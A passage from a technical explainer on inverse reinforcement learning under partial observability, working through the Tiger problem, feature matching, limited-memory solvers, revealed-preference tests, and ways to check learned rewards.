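Opening the right-hand door at a belief of 0.97 therefore counts as 0.97 of a prize and 0.03 of a tiger. With a discount factor of 0.75, the short record above collects 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 listens, 0.546 prizes and 0.017 tigers. With $M$ records of $H$ steps, the estimate of the expert's feature expectations is

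$$\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\phi(b_t^m,a_t^m).$$

Averaging over the belief also removes some noise, because the estimate doesn't depend on where the tiger happened to be.

Choi and Kim cut their records at 20 steps for Tiger. For this expert, everything after that is worth less than 0.03, out of a total of 1.93. The general bound only limits the missing part to 1.27, which would be a large share of the total.

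### Feature matching, step by step

Choi and Kim's feature-matching algorithm adapts Abbeel and Ng's method for MDPs. It starts with random weights $\alpha$ and an empty list of policies, and then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the POMDP for the reward with the current weights, and add the resulting policy to the list.
2. Compute that policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$. The policy is a controller, so this means solving linear equations for the discounted number of visits to each combination of node and state.
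3. Find the weights that give the expert the largest lead $t$ over every policy on the list:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } \quad & t \\ \text{subject to } \quad & \alpha^T\hat\mu_E \ge \alpha^T\mu(\pi) + t \quad \text{for every listed } \pi, \\ & \lVert\alpha\rVert_2 \le 1. \end{aligned}$$

4. If $t$ is below a small threshold, solve the POMDP once more for the new weights and stop.

The algorithm returns the reward whose policy came closest to the expert's feature expectations in any round.

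The next table shows a worked example on Tiger with the five-node expert, starting from the guess that only the prize matters. It uses the expert's exact feature expectations, which are 3.23 listens, 0.75 prizes and 0.02 tigers. The lead in each row is the value of $t$ found when choosing that row's weights.

| Weights (listen, prize, tiger) | Lead | Best policy under these weights | Its feature expectations |
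|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | – | Open a door at once | 0, 2, 2 |
| 0.81, −0.31, −0.50 | 3.99 | Always listen | 4, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.51 | Open when one roar ahead | 2.29, 1.46, 0.26 |
| 0.31, 0.50, −0.81 | 0.12 | Open when two roars ahead | 3.23, 0.75, 0.02 |

The first guess at the reward weights produces an agent that opens doors recklessly, so the second set penalises opening any door. The resulting agent never opens one, and the third set distinguishes between finding the prize and finding the tiger. The fourth set produces the expert's own policy, after which no weights can make the expert score higher than the agent.

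Exactly one of the three features applies at each step, so subtracting the same number from all three weights, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. The last row gives a positive reward for listening, unlike the true reward, but its weights can be shifted and rescaled so that listening is −1 and the prize is +10. The tiger's door is then about −63, compared with −100 in the true reward. Both penalties lie in the range of 34 to 164 found earlier, so the recorded behaviour fits both equally well.

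The stopping threshold must be chosen carefully because a small lead for the expert can correspond to a large difference in reward. Before the final round, the expert's lead was only 0.12, so a random mixture of the listed policies had nearly the same feature expectations. That mixture listens forever in 53% of runs and opens after one roar in the other 47%. Under Tiger's original rewards it earns −8.5, compared with the expert's 1.93. The lead looks small only because it is calculated with weights of length 1, while the original rewards have length 100.5.

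Abbeel and Ng would return a mixture of policies if it were close enough to the expert. Choi and Kim can't, because they want to recover a reward function and have no way to find one that would produce the mixture. They can bound how much less reward the closest single policy collects than the expert, but they say only that they hope the reward function behind that policy resembles the true one.

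One of their other two algorithms compares estimated values at every recorded belief and chooses weights with a linear program. The other replaces the optimisation in step 3 with a geometric projection.

### What 2,000 records cost

Choi and Kim sampled 2,000 trajectories for each of their five test problems. On 1d Maze and the 5×5 grid, all three algorithms matched the expert within 25 seconds. The table gives the other results as the learned policy's value under the true reward, with the running time in brackets. The times are from 2011.

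| Problem | Features | Expert | Comparing values | Feature matching | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 1.93 | 1.79 (10 s) | 1.93 (7 s) | 1.93 (4 s) |
| Heaven/Hell | 5 | 8.64 | 8.49 (19 s) | 8.64 (12 s) | 8.64 (9 s) |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 5.70 (6 min) | 8.64 (6 min) | 8.64 (16 min) |
| Heaven/Hell | 80 | 8.64 | 8.47 (7 min) | 8.64 (12 min) | 8.64 (14 min) |
| Rock Sample | 11 | 21.11 | 20.84 (2.4 h) | 20.05 (2.4 h) | 20.38 (2.9 h) |
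| Rock Sample | 17 | 21.11 | 20.83 (6.0 h) | 20.62 (3.0 h) | 20.16 (7.7 h) |
| Rock Sample | 1,024 | 21.11 | −26.42 (8.7 h) | 17.83 (3.7 h) | 19.05 (4.5 h) |

The smallest feature sets make the problem much easier than it would be in practice. Choi and Kim built them by grouping state–action pairs that have the same true reward, so the observer already knew where the rewards lay and had only to find their sizes. Rock Sample's 1,024 features, one for almost every combination of state and action, leave the observer closer to knowing nothing. With these, the value-comparing algorithm produced a rover that earned less than 0, the score for staying on the map and never sampling a rock.

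Choi and Kim think comparing values is less reliable because weights far from the true ones can still produce a very small difference in value. Feature expectations don't depend on the weights. They also ran a separate test on Tiger, repeating it 100 times for each number of records. Feature matching also needed the fewest records there to come close to the expert. Projection did worst with few records but improved quickly.

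The Rock Sample results also show what the forward solver contributes. With the expert's full controller and one-step tests, Choi and Kim needed only seconds, but the policy for the learned reward earned 13.42 less than the expert. Feature matching and projection, which used recorded behaviour and ran a solver repeatedly during learning, came within about 3.3 of the expert even with 1,024 features. Comparing the expert's policy with strong alternatives helped more here than having the full policy, although the two approaches also choose among rewards differently.

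Choi and Kim give two figures for the share of running time that the algorithms spent solving POMDPs. In their results section, they report an average of 78.83%, the unweighted mean over the 27 combinations of problem, features and algorithm. In their conclusion, they put the share above 95%, but only 11 of the 27 combinations exceed that, including all six Heaven/Hell runs with 20 or 80 features. For feature matching on Rock Sample with 17 features, the share was 25%. Weighting each combination by its running time gives about 74%, so 78.83% describes the experiments better than 95% does.

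Either way, the solver usually takes more computing time than any other step. Choi and Kim add that a POMDP with guessed rewards takes longer to solve than an ordinary one, because the guessed rewards and their best policies are often complicated.

### Limiting the learner's memory

One way to reduce the computation in each round is to search only among policies with little memory. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* to rewards that a neural network can represent and to a simulated robot.

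Both versions choose between rewards by causal entropy instead of by margin. Causal entropy measures how random the agent's actions are, given only what has happened up to that point. Among policies that collect the same expected reward as the expert, the learner prefers the most random one, since it assumes least about what the records don't show. If $H(\sigma)$ is the discounted causal entropy of policy $\sigma$, $R_\theta(\sigma)$ its expected reward under parameters $\theta$ and $\bar R_\theta$ the expert's estimated reward, the problem is

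$$\min_\theta \max_\sigma \; H(\sigma) + R_\theta(\sigma) - \bar R_\theta.$$

The inner maximum is the forward problem with a bonus for randomness. The outer step compares the learner's feature totals with the expert's. For example, if the learner drives over more gravel than the expert did, the algorithm lowers the reward for gravel and solves the forward problem again.

The inner problem is difficult because the policy can use only observations. Let $\mu(s)$ be the discounted number of visits to state $s$, $\nu(s,a)$ the number of times the agent takes action $a$ there, and $\sigma(a \mid z)$ the probability of taking $a$ after observing $z$. Then

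$$\nu(s,a) = \mu(s)\sum_z P(z \mid s)\,\sigma(a \mid z).$$

The problem is non-convex because it multiplies two unknowns, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so a search can get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal. Finding the best limited-memory policy is NP-hard even in the simple case that Vlassis and colleagues studied.

Djeumou and colleagues replace the product of visits and probability with a linear approximation around the previous solution, which turns each step into a linear program. Suppose the previous solution had 2 visits and a probability of 0.5. If these rise to 2.2 and 0.55, the true product is 1.21 and the approximation gives 1.20. If they rise to 4 and 1, the true product is 4 but the approximation gives 3. The algorithm therefore limits how far the probabilities may move in one step. It then computes the exact visits for the new policy and keeps the policy only if the true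 objective is no worse. Otherwise, it returns to the previous solution and tries a smaller step.

Djeumou and colleagues give the policy memory by building a larger POMDP, whose states combine the original state with a memory node, and looking for a memoryless policy in that larger POMDP. The next table compares their method with SARSOP, an established solver that plans over reachable beliefs. In the Maze task, the agent sees only the walls around it. In Intercept, it must catch a player who is trying to leave, and in Evade, it must reach a destination before a faster player catches it.

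| Problem | States | Limited memory: value (time) | SARSOP: value (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no memory | 17 | 39.24 (0.1 s) | 47.83 (0.24 s) |
| Maze, ten memory nodes | 161 | 46.32 (2.0 s) | As above |
| Intercept, with slipping | 1,321 | 19.81 (13 s) | 19.81 (81 s) |
| Evade, with slipping | 2,081 | 96.79 (26 s) | 95.28 (3,600 s) |
| Evade, larger map | 36,361 | 94.97 (3,600 s) | None within an hour |

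SARSOP is the better choice for the small maze. Limited memory becomes worthwhile at a few thousand states, where tracking a probability for every state takes a lot of computation. But these times are for solving the forward problem once, with a known reward. An observer learning the reward has to solve it in every round, although each search starts from the previous round's policy and may finish sooner.

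The learner did infer a reward in the robot experiment, which had 3,350 states and 944 observations. An expert drove a simulated vehicle through a village ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel. The learner could see only four grid cells in each direction and classified terrain correctly 90% of the time. It received the ten drives and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. The rule required a probability of at least 0.9 that the learner would avoid gravel until it reached the goal. The learner kept off the gravel only when it had the rule. The expert had often driven on gravel, so the drives alone were poor evidence of its preference.

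Rules of this kind helped most when the expert could see more than the learner, which differs from Choi and Kim's setting. In the maze, Djeumou and colleagues compared learning from an expert who saw the full state with learning from one who did not. With the better-informed expert, the learned policy's reward was 57% lower without memory and 18% lower with ten memory nodes. There was almost no drop when they added a rule against entering the bad cells.

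The rule can make it harder to infer the expert's goals from the learned reward. If the rule already keeps the learner off the gravel, the reward may not need to penalise gravel, and could fail in a task without the rule. The search for a policy can also stop at a local optimum. When the learner's features differ from the expert's, the algorithm changes the reward, even if the reward was right and the search had missed a better policy.

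### Training one policy for many rewards

Instead of making each forward solve cheaper, the observer can do all the solving beforehand. In Tiger with the usual rewards for listening and the prize, a short calculation covers every penalty up to 164:

| Penalty for the tiger's door | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 4.4 | Open a door at once |
| 4.4 to 34 | Open when one roar ahead |
| 34 to 164 | Open when two roars ahead |

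An observer who has this table can use the expert's behaviour to look up the range of penalties without solving anything again. A table becomes impractical with more unknowns. Six unknown rewards with ten possible values each would require a million entries.

Inverse rational control replaces the table with a neural network. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues train a single network that takes the agent's belief and a set of parameters as inputs. The parameters describe the reward and what the agent assumes about its environment. They vary during training, so the network learns how the best action changes with them. The observer then keeps the network fixed and searches for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. This search can use gradients because the network's output changes smoothly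 with its inputs.

Kwon and colleagues designed the method for studying animals in neuroscience. Like Straub and Rothkopf's method, it averages over what the subject might have perceived. They tested it on simulated agents so that they could compare the inferred parameters with the true ones. The agents steer towards a target after seeing it only briefly.

Since the parameters include the agent's assumptions, the method can also describe an expert with a mistaken model. With Choi and Kim's loop, the observer would have to explain that expert's errors through the reward. But the observer must choose the family of rewards before training, and the network only approximates the best policy for each reward in that family. If the network's policy is poor for some parameters, the search may reject them even when they are the expert's. In small problems, comparing the network with an exact solver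 at a few parameter settings would help to detect this.

### Tests that need no solver

Economists have long studied the related question of whether any preferences could explain a person's purchases. They can answer it without solving the buyer's optimization problem. Suppose a buyer has 1 dollar a day to spend on two goods. On Monday the first good costs 50 cents and the second 25 cents, and the buyer takes two of the first. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes two of the second. On each day the other day's purchase would have cost only 50 cents, so the buyer preferred each bundle to the other. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain these choices.

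Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy uses to test whether a radar is optimising something, generalises the argument. Let $p_k$ be the prices and $x_k$ the purchase on occasion $k$. For a radar, these stand for the movements of a target and the radar's response. The behaviour is consistent with maximising some increasing utility exactly when there are numbers $u_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ with

$$u_s - u_k \le \lambda_k\,p_k^T(x_s - x_k) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } s.$$

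Because the inequalities can be rescaled, a linear program can require $\lambda_k \ge 1$ instead. For $N$ occasions it has $2N$ unknowns and about $N^2$ constraints, so 50 occasions need 100 unknowns and 2,500 constraints. Any solution also gives a utility function that explains the data:

$$U(x) = \min_k \big\{u_k + \lambda_k\,p_k^T(x - x_k)\big\}.$$

Unlike this test, Krishnamurthy's test based on revealed posteriors involves hidden states. It includes the condition on final actions described earlier and also requires the agent to have gathered the right amount of information for each environment.

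For example, suppose an agent opens one door per trial and the prize is 10. It picks the right door in 85% of trials when the tiger's penalty is 20, and in 97% when the penalty is 100. With the lower penalty, 97% accuracy would have raised the expected reward from opening a door from 5.5 to 9.1, but the agent didn't gather the extra information for that gain of 3.6. It did gather it with the higher penalty, where the same improvement raised the expected reward from −6.5 to 6.7, a gain of 13.2. Gathering the extra information must therefore reduce the agent's utility by between 3.6 and 13.2, if the reduction is the same in both environments. The analyst can calculate this range without knowing how the agent listens or how reliable its hearing is.

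If the agent had instead been more accurate with the lower penalty, the cost of information would have to be both at most 3.6 and at least 13.2, so no cost could explain its behaviour. Choi and Kim's loop doesn't check for such contradictions and would return some reward anyway.

The test is still a small feasibility problem when the rewards are also unknown. For $E$ environments, $S$ states and $A$ actions, it has $E(SA+1)$ unknowns and $E^2 + E(A^2 - A - 1)$ inequalities. Two environments with two tiger positions and two doors give 10 unknowns and 6 inequalities.

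A constant reward with equal information costs satisfies these inequalities for any behaviour, although Krishnamurthy presents them as necessary and sufficient. So the test can reject an agent only if the analyst knows enough about the rewards to rule out constant ones, as in the example with a known prize and penalties. Afriat's test avoids this problem because it requires utility to increase with every good.

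The test also requires unusual data, because the analyst must know the true state and watch the agent many times in at least two environments. A hospital may be able to find out later what condition a patient had, but it can rarely vary the consequences of a mistake.

### Planning less far ahead

Shortening the planning horizon is another way to save time. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that it can also improve the result in MDPs with few expert demonstrations. They argue that a longer horizon lets the observer fit the demonstrations with a wider range of policies, which makes fitting chance patterns in the data more likely.

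Suppose the expert uses a discount factor $\gamma_0$, and the observer learns from $N$ state–action pairs with a smaller factor $\gamma$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $\Pi_\gamma$ be the set of policies that are optimal for some permitted reward at $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's shortfall under the true reward and $\gamma_0$ is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

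The first term is the error from limited data, and it grows with $\gamma$. The second is the error from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_0$. An intermediate value of $\gamma$ can therefore give the smallest total error.

The bound is too loose to help choose $\gamma$. In a 5×5 grid with four actions, $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a million state–action pairs give a bound of 90 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 72 at 0.98 and 91 at 0.9, if $\Pi_\gamma$ includes every deterministic policy. No policy can fall short by more than 100, so even a bound of 72 guarantees little.

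Part of the explanation also depends on a definition that seems too broad. Xu and colleagues say that $\Pi_\gamma$ grows with $\gamma$, but for any deterministic policy, they permit a reward that equals 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other. That reward makes the policy optimal at every discount factor, so $\Pi_\gamma$ would always contain every deterministic policy. The set could grow with $\gamma$ if the rewards were more restricted, for instance if they could depend only on the state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ produces the trade-off in either case.

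Xu and colleagues choose the discount factor by cross-validation. They hold back some of the demonstrations, learn a reward from the rest at several discount factors, and keep the factor whose learned reward best predicts the held-back actions. They added this step to two existing algorithms, one based on Ng and Russell's linear program and one on maximum entropy. The results on four tasks supported their analysis.

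That result covers only visible states, but lowering the discount factor could reduce planning computation even more when the state is hidden. In Tiger, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 cuts the number of decisions needed to plan to within 0.1 from 29 to 11, which shrinks a policy tree from 537 million nodes to 2,047.

In Tiger, an observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would conclude from the expert's wait for two roars that the penalty is between about 43 and 224, whereas the correct range is 34 to 164. The ranges mostly overlap, and both contain the true penalty of 100. The error could be much larger in a task where information becomes useful only after many steps, because this observer would see no reason to gather it and might conclude that the expert enjoys gathering it.

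### Newer solvers and neural policies

The running times above are from 2011 and 2023, and newer solvers and hardware should improve on them. An observer can use a better solver with little change to the rest of the loop. Choi and Kim suggested using solvers that return a map from beliefs to actions instead of a controller. The observer would then have to estimate feature expectations by simulation. Raskin's 2026 method, which produces controllers with formal guarantees, would fit the loop directly.

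Neural networks can make beliefs unnecessary. A recurrent network carries a summary of the history from one step to the next, and it can learn to act by trial and error in a simulator. The observer then doesn't need to list the states, so the method can handle problems far larger than those in the tables above.

An observer can reject a candidate reward if a trained network earns clearly more than the expert under it. If the network earns less, the reward may fit or the training may have failed, so the observer can't confirm the reward. Any solver that finds only local optima has the same limitation. The solvers and networks of 2025 and 2026 can't remove this problem in general, because checking a candidate reward is PSPACE-hard.

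### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on the size of the problem, what the observer recorded and whether several rewards need testing. The methods can be combined. For example, an observer can shorten the horizon in any of the first three.

| Method | Suitable when | What the observer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching with a full solver | The model is known, with up to a few hundred states and a short list of features | Time, since every round needs a new solution |
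| Limited memory with repeated linear programs | The model is known, with thousands of states, and there may be a rule about the task | Any guarantee that the policy found is the best one |
| One network for a family of rewards | There are many agents to study and only a few unknown parameters | Exact policies, and any reward outside the family |
| Revealed preference tests | The true states are known and the agent acts in several environments | A single answer, and most tasks with many steps |
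| A shorter horizon | There are few records and information pays off quickly | Accuracy about delayed rewards, with no theorem for hidden states |

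## Checking a learned reward

Once a method returns a reward, the observer has to decide whether to trust it. Choi and Kim could compare their learned rewards with the true ones because they had generated the experts' behaviour from known rewards, but they still had to decide what to compare.

### Close numbers, different behaviour

Choi and Kim use Tiger to show why the obvious measure, the distance between the learned and true rewards, is misleading. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Choi and Kim learned the first candidate below with their linear programs, then shifted it to restore the reward of −1 for listening. They chose the second to illustrate the measure's flaw.

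| Reward | Listen | Prize | Tiger | Distance from the true reward | True value of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| First candidate | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Second candidate | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

The second candidate is closer to the true reward but leads to a worse policy. Doubling every reward in Tiger doesn't change the best policy, even though the doubled reward is much further from the true one, at a distance of 142. The zero reward is just as far away, but it makes every policy equally good.

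The change in reward matters if it makes a different policy best. With the prize at 10 and the tiger at −100, waiting for a lead of two roars is best as long as the reward for listening is less than about 3.043. At 3.05, waiting for a lead of three is better, but only by 0.002 out of a total of 15. Waiting for a lead of three earns 0.60 under the true reward. Choi and Kim's figure of 1.02 may differ because their solver is approximate and the two policies are so nearly tied.

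The first candidate appears to lie exactly on such a boundary. Waiting for two roars is worth the same as waiting for three when the prize is about 5.684, and the distance of 6.10 fits a prize of 5.684 better than the rounded 5.68. Linear programs often return solutions on the edge of the permitted region. A solver given this reward could return either rule, so the value of 1.93 depends partly on how the solver breaks ties.

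Closeness does guarantee something. If every entry of the learned reward is within $e$ of the true one, no policy's value changes by more than $e/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy for the learned reward therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the second candidate, $e$ is 4.05 and the bound is 32.4, while the actual loss is 1.34. The guarantee is useful only when the rewards are very close.

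### Two ways to measure the loss

Choi and Kim compare policies instead. Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy, $\pi_L$ the best policy the solver finds for the learned reward $R_L$, and $R^*$ the true reward. With $V^\pi(b_0;R)$ for the value of a policy from the start under reward $R$, the two measures are

$$\begin{aligned} D(R_L) &= \big|V^{\pi_E}(b_0;R_L) - V^{\pi_L}(b_0;R_L)\big|, \\ D(R^*) &= \big|V^{\pi_E}(b_0;R^*) - V^{\pi_L}(b_0;R^*)\big|. \end{aligned}$$

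Two losses help check a learned reward. The first, measured under the learned reward, is zero if that reward explains the expert's behaviour. The second, measured under the true reward, is what someone gives up by acting on the learned reward.

A reward can have zero loss on the first measure and a large loss on the second. The zero reward always has a first loss of zero, but a solver given that reward could return a policy that opens a door at every step. In Tiger, that policy has a true value of −180, so the second loss is about 182. The first loss also shrinks when the observer scales the reward down, so it means little without the range of the rewards.

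Rock Sample is a less extreme example. The reward that Choi and Kim learned from the expert's full controller had a first loss of 0 and a second loss of 13.42. The new policy and the expert's policy had equal value under the learned reward, but the expert's had almost three times as much value under the true reward.

Choi and Kim suggest that their linear program's objective may be poorly suited to choosing among the infinitely many rewards that satisfy its constraints. This is plausible because the sum of the margins can be large even if some of them are zero, and setting rewards to zero for sparsity can remove the differences that separate good policies from bad ones. The cause remains uncertain because Choi and Kim do not print the Rock Sample reward, which has 1,032 entries.

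An observer can look for such ties without knowing the true reward by changing the learned reward slightly and solving for the best policy again. In the first Tiger candidate, moving the prize up or down by 0.01 switches the best policy between waiting for two roars and waiting for three. If small changes produce very different policies, the learned reward does not reliably determine which policy to follow.

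Computing the second loss requires the true reward, which an observer using IRL doesn't have, but the loss can still serve as a goal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it this way for MDPs that share a reward but have different transitions. The learner chooses which of these environments to watch the expert in, and seeks a reward whose best policies would do well in all of them under the expert's own reward. Directly measuring how well this worked requires a simulation with a known reward.

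If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\alpha^*$, the observer can bound the second loss. The loss is at most $\lVert\alpha^*\rVert_2$ times the distance between the two policies' feature expectations. In Tiger, the feature expectations of the policies that wait for two and three roars are 0.454 apart, and the true weights have length 100.5. This gives a bound of 45.6, far above the actual loss of 1.34.

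### Certifying a reward with bounds

The first loss can be computed without the true reward, but it requires the best policy under the learned reward, which an approximate solver like Choi and Kim's may not find.

Some POMDP solvers, including SARSOP, maintain two bounds on the optimal value. The lower bound $L$ is the value of a policy that the solver has found. The upper bound $U$ is a number that no policy can exceed. An observer with the expert's controller can compute the expert's value $V_E$ under the candidate reward by solving linear equations. The expert's true shortfall then satisfies

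$$\max(0,\,L - V_E) \;\le\; V^*(b_0) - V_E \;\le\; U - V_E.$$

If $U - V_E$ is at most $\epsilon$, the observer has certified that the expert is within $\epsilon$ of optimal. If $L - V_E$ is greater than $\epsilon$, the candidate reward fails. Otherwise the solver has to keep running.

Suppose the observer tests three penalties for Tiger with a tolerance of 0.1, and the solver stops with these bounds:

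| Penalty | Expert's value | Solver's bounds | Expert's shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.93 | 1.93 to 2.00 | At most 0.07 | Certified |
| 170 | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| 200 | −0.40 | 0.34 to 0.37 | 0.74 to 0.77 | Rejected |

The observer needs a good policy to reject a reward and a good upper bound on the optimal value to accept one, so a solver that returns only a policy can never show that a reward should be accepted.

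The simplest upper bound assumes that the agent can see the state. In Tiger, that agent would collect the prize at every step and earn 40, so the bound is far too high to be useful. Another approach is to approximate the optimal value by some function $\hat V$ and check how nearly it satisfies the equation for the optimal value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the standard result for MDPs, which also applies to the belief-state MDP. If the two sides of the equation differ by at most $r$ at every belief, $\hat V$ is within $r/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal value everywhere.

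A mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.04 when the discount factor is 0.75, and up to 1 when it is 0.99. The bound requires the largest mismatch over the whole belief space, but neural networks are usually trained to minimise the average mismatch over a sample of points. That average can be small even if the mismatch is large elsewhere.

The observer can certify a whole range of rewards by checking only its endpoints. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the optimal value is the maximum of many linear functions, which is convex. The expert's shortfall is the optimal value minus the expert's value, which is linear, so the shortfall is also convex. If it is at most 0.1 at penalties of 40 and 160, it is at most 0.1 at every penalty in between. With several unknown rewards, certifying the corners of a region is enough to certify all of it.

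Making the two bounds meet still requires solving the forward problem, so the worst-case difficulty is the same. If the observer has only records, $V_E$ is an estimate, and the tolerance must include its sampling error. Even a perfect certificate covers only the first loss, so the second could still be large.

### Mistaking a belief for a preference

All of these checks assume that the observer rebuilds the expert's beliefs using the same model as the expert. An observer with a different model may mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in goals.

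Take the Tiger expert who cares only about the next reward, listens after one roar and opens after two from the same side. This expert believes that its hearing is 85% accurate, so it acts at beliefs of 0.85 and 0.97. An observer who puts the accuracy at 70% would calculate beliefs of 0.70 and 0.845 instead. With the prize at 10 and listening at −1, the two choices then require

$$-1 \ge 0.70 \times 10 - 0.30\,P, \qquad 0.845 \times 10 - 0.155\,P \ge -1.$$

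The observer concludes that the penalty $P$ is between about 27 and 61. The correct beliefs give a range of 63 to 354, which does not overlap with the first. For the expert who plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.75, the same mistake changes the range from 34–164 to about 19–38. In both cases the observer greatly underestimates how much the expert wants to avoid the tiger.

The expert, rather than the observer, could be wrong about how accurate its hearing is. If its hearing is really 70% accurate but it believes the figure is 85%, an observer with the true model would make exactly the same inference. The observer can use the recorded roars to help tell the two cases apart, because two roars in a row come from the same side 74.5% of the time at 85% accuracy but only 58% of the time at 70%. With enough records, the observer can correct its own model this way, but it cannot learn from the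 roars what the expert believes about its hearing.

People find this ambiguity natural. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw one of two short episodes and wrote explanations of the agent's behavior. In one episode a noodle shop was closed, and participants weren't told whether the agent knew the facts. False beliefs and preferences ranked above inconsistency over time as explanations, both among the participants and in a formal model.

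One response is to infer the model and the reward together. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, did this for a version of Tiger with four unknowns: the chance that the tiger starts on the left, the accuracy of listening for each side, and the penalty. They scored each candidate set of values by how well it predicted both the roars and the actions of an expert who usually took better actions but sometimes took worse ones.

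The experiment used 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, and the unknowns were estimated separately from each demonstration. The true penalty was 100. The sampling method started with a guess centred on 50, and its estimates averaged about 86. Its typical error in estimating the accuracy of hearing a tiger on the left was 0.047, compared with 0.145 for the better of two methods that learned only from the roars. Policies based on its estimates earned an average reward of 1.04 per step, close to the expert's 1.15.

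Those results depend on the assumption that the expert knows the true model, which is why the expert's actions reveal how accurate listening is. If the expert were overconfident, the roars would imply one accuracy and the actions another, and the same method would have to reconcile the two. The method also has to solve a POMDP for every candidate, and each run of the sampler took 1,000 steps.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that the agent acts rationally on a model that may be wrong. They simulated an animal that moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears, with coloured lights as an unreliable cue. Food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per step, but the agent assumed 0.20. It also misjudged how quickly food disappeared and how informative the colours were. The method used the agent's actions and observations to recover both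 its mistaken model and how much travelling and pressing a button reduced its reward.

Wu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about certain numbers. They also fix the value of food at 1, which sets the scale of the costs. Without such restrictions, many combinations of beliefs and rewards could explain the same behaviour. Kwon and colleagues use neural networks to extend the approach to continuous tasks.

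### Learning from comparisons

An observer can ask people which of two recorded runs they prefer, which avoids having to judge whether behaviour is optimal. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this method when the state is hidden and the learner has only an estimated model of the environment's dynamics. The analysis is meant for systems such as language models, which receive a user's words but not the user's goals or beliefs.

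They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one run depends on the difference in total reward:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}.$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the expected total rewards of the two equal-length runs, given the correct beliefs at each step. As in feature matching, the learner rebuilds the beliefs in each run, averages known features over them, and adds up the results. It then finds the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable.

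In one three-step run of Tiger, the agent hears two roars from the left and then opens the right-hand door. In another, it opens that door after one roar and then listens once for the next tiger. Both runs include two listens, so they differ only in the chance of finding the prize, which is 0.97 in the first and 0.85 in the second. If we divide Tiger's rewards by 10 to suit the formula, the difference in expected total reward is 0.12 × 11, or about 1.32. People would then prefer the first run 79% of the time.

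This calculation involves no other policies. Fitting the weights is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Rebuilding the beliefs for 10,000 comparisons of ten-step runs with 20 states takes about 80 million basic operations, which a computer can do quickly. How often one run is preferred to another also shows how much better it is, whereas an optimal expert's choice shows only which option is better.

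But the method still needs the right beliefs. A learner that thinks hearing is 70% accurate would calculate chances of 0.845 and 0.70 for the two runs. To explain the 79%, it would estimate the gap between the rewards for the prize and the tiger at 91 instead of 110. With a known prize of 10, it would estimate a penalty of 81 instead of 100. More comparisons would make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate.

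### When belief errors stay small

A wrong model introduces a new error at every update. Zolnouri and Cayci give a condition under which these errors do not build up. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they share no outcomes. The condition is

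$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

When this condition holds, the expected error in the belief is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error from one step. In the four-state example, $\kappa_P = 0.71$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.32$, so $\alpha = 0.88$ and the multiplier is about 8.

The Tiger problem fails this test badly. Listening leaves the tiger in place, so $\kappa_P = 0$, and the roars have an overlap of 0.3, which gives $\alpha = 3.1$. The problem would meet the condition only if the tiger moved to a random door on more than two thirds of all steps, and listening would then be of little use.

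Yet belief errors do not build up in Tiger. If an observer assumes a listening accuracy of 70% instead of 85%, their belief is off by 0.15 after one roar, 0.125 when one side leads by two roars, and 0.07 when it leads by three. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict when the state changes little or almost predictably.

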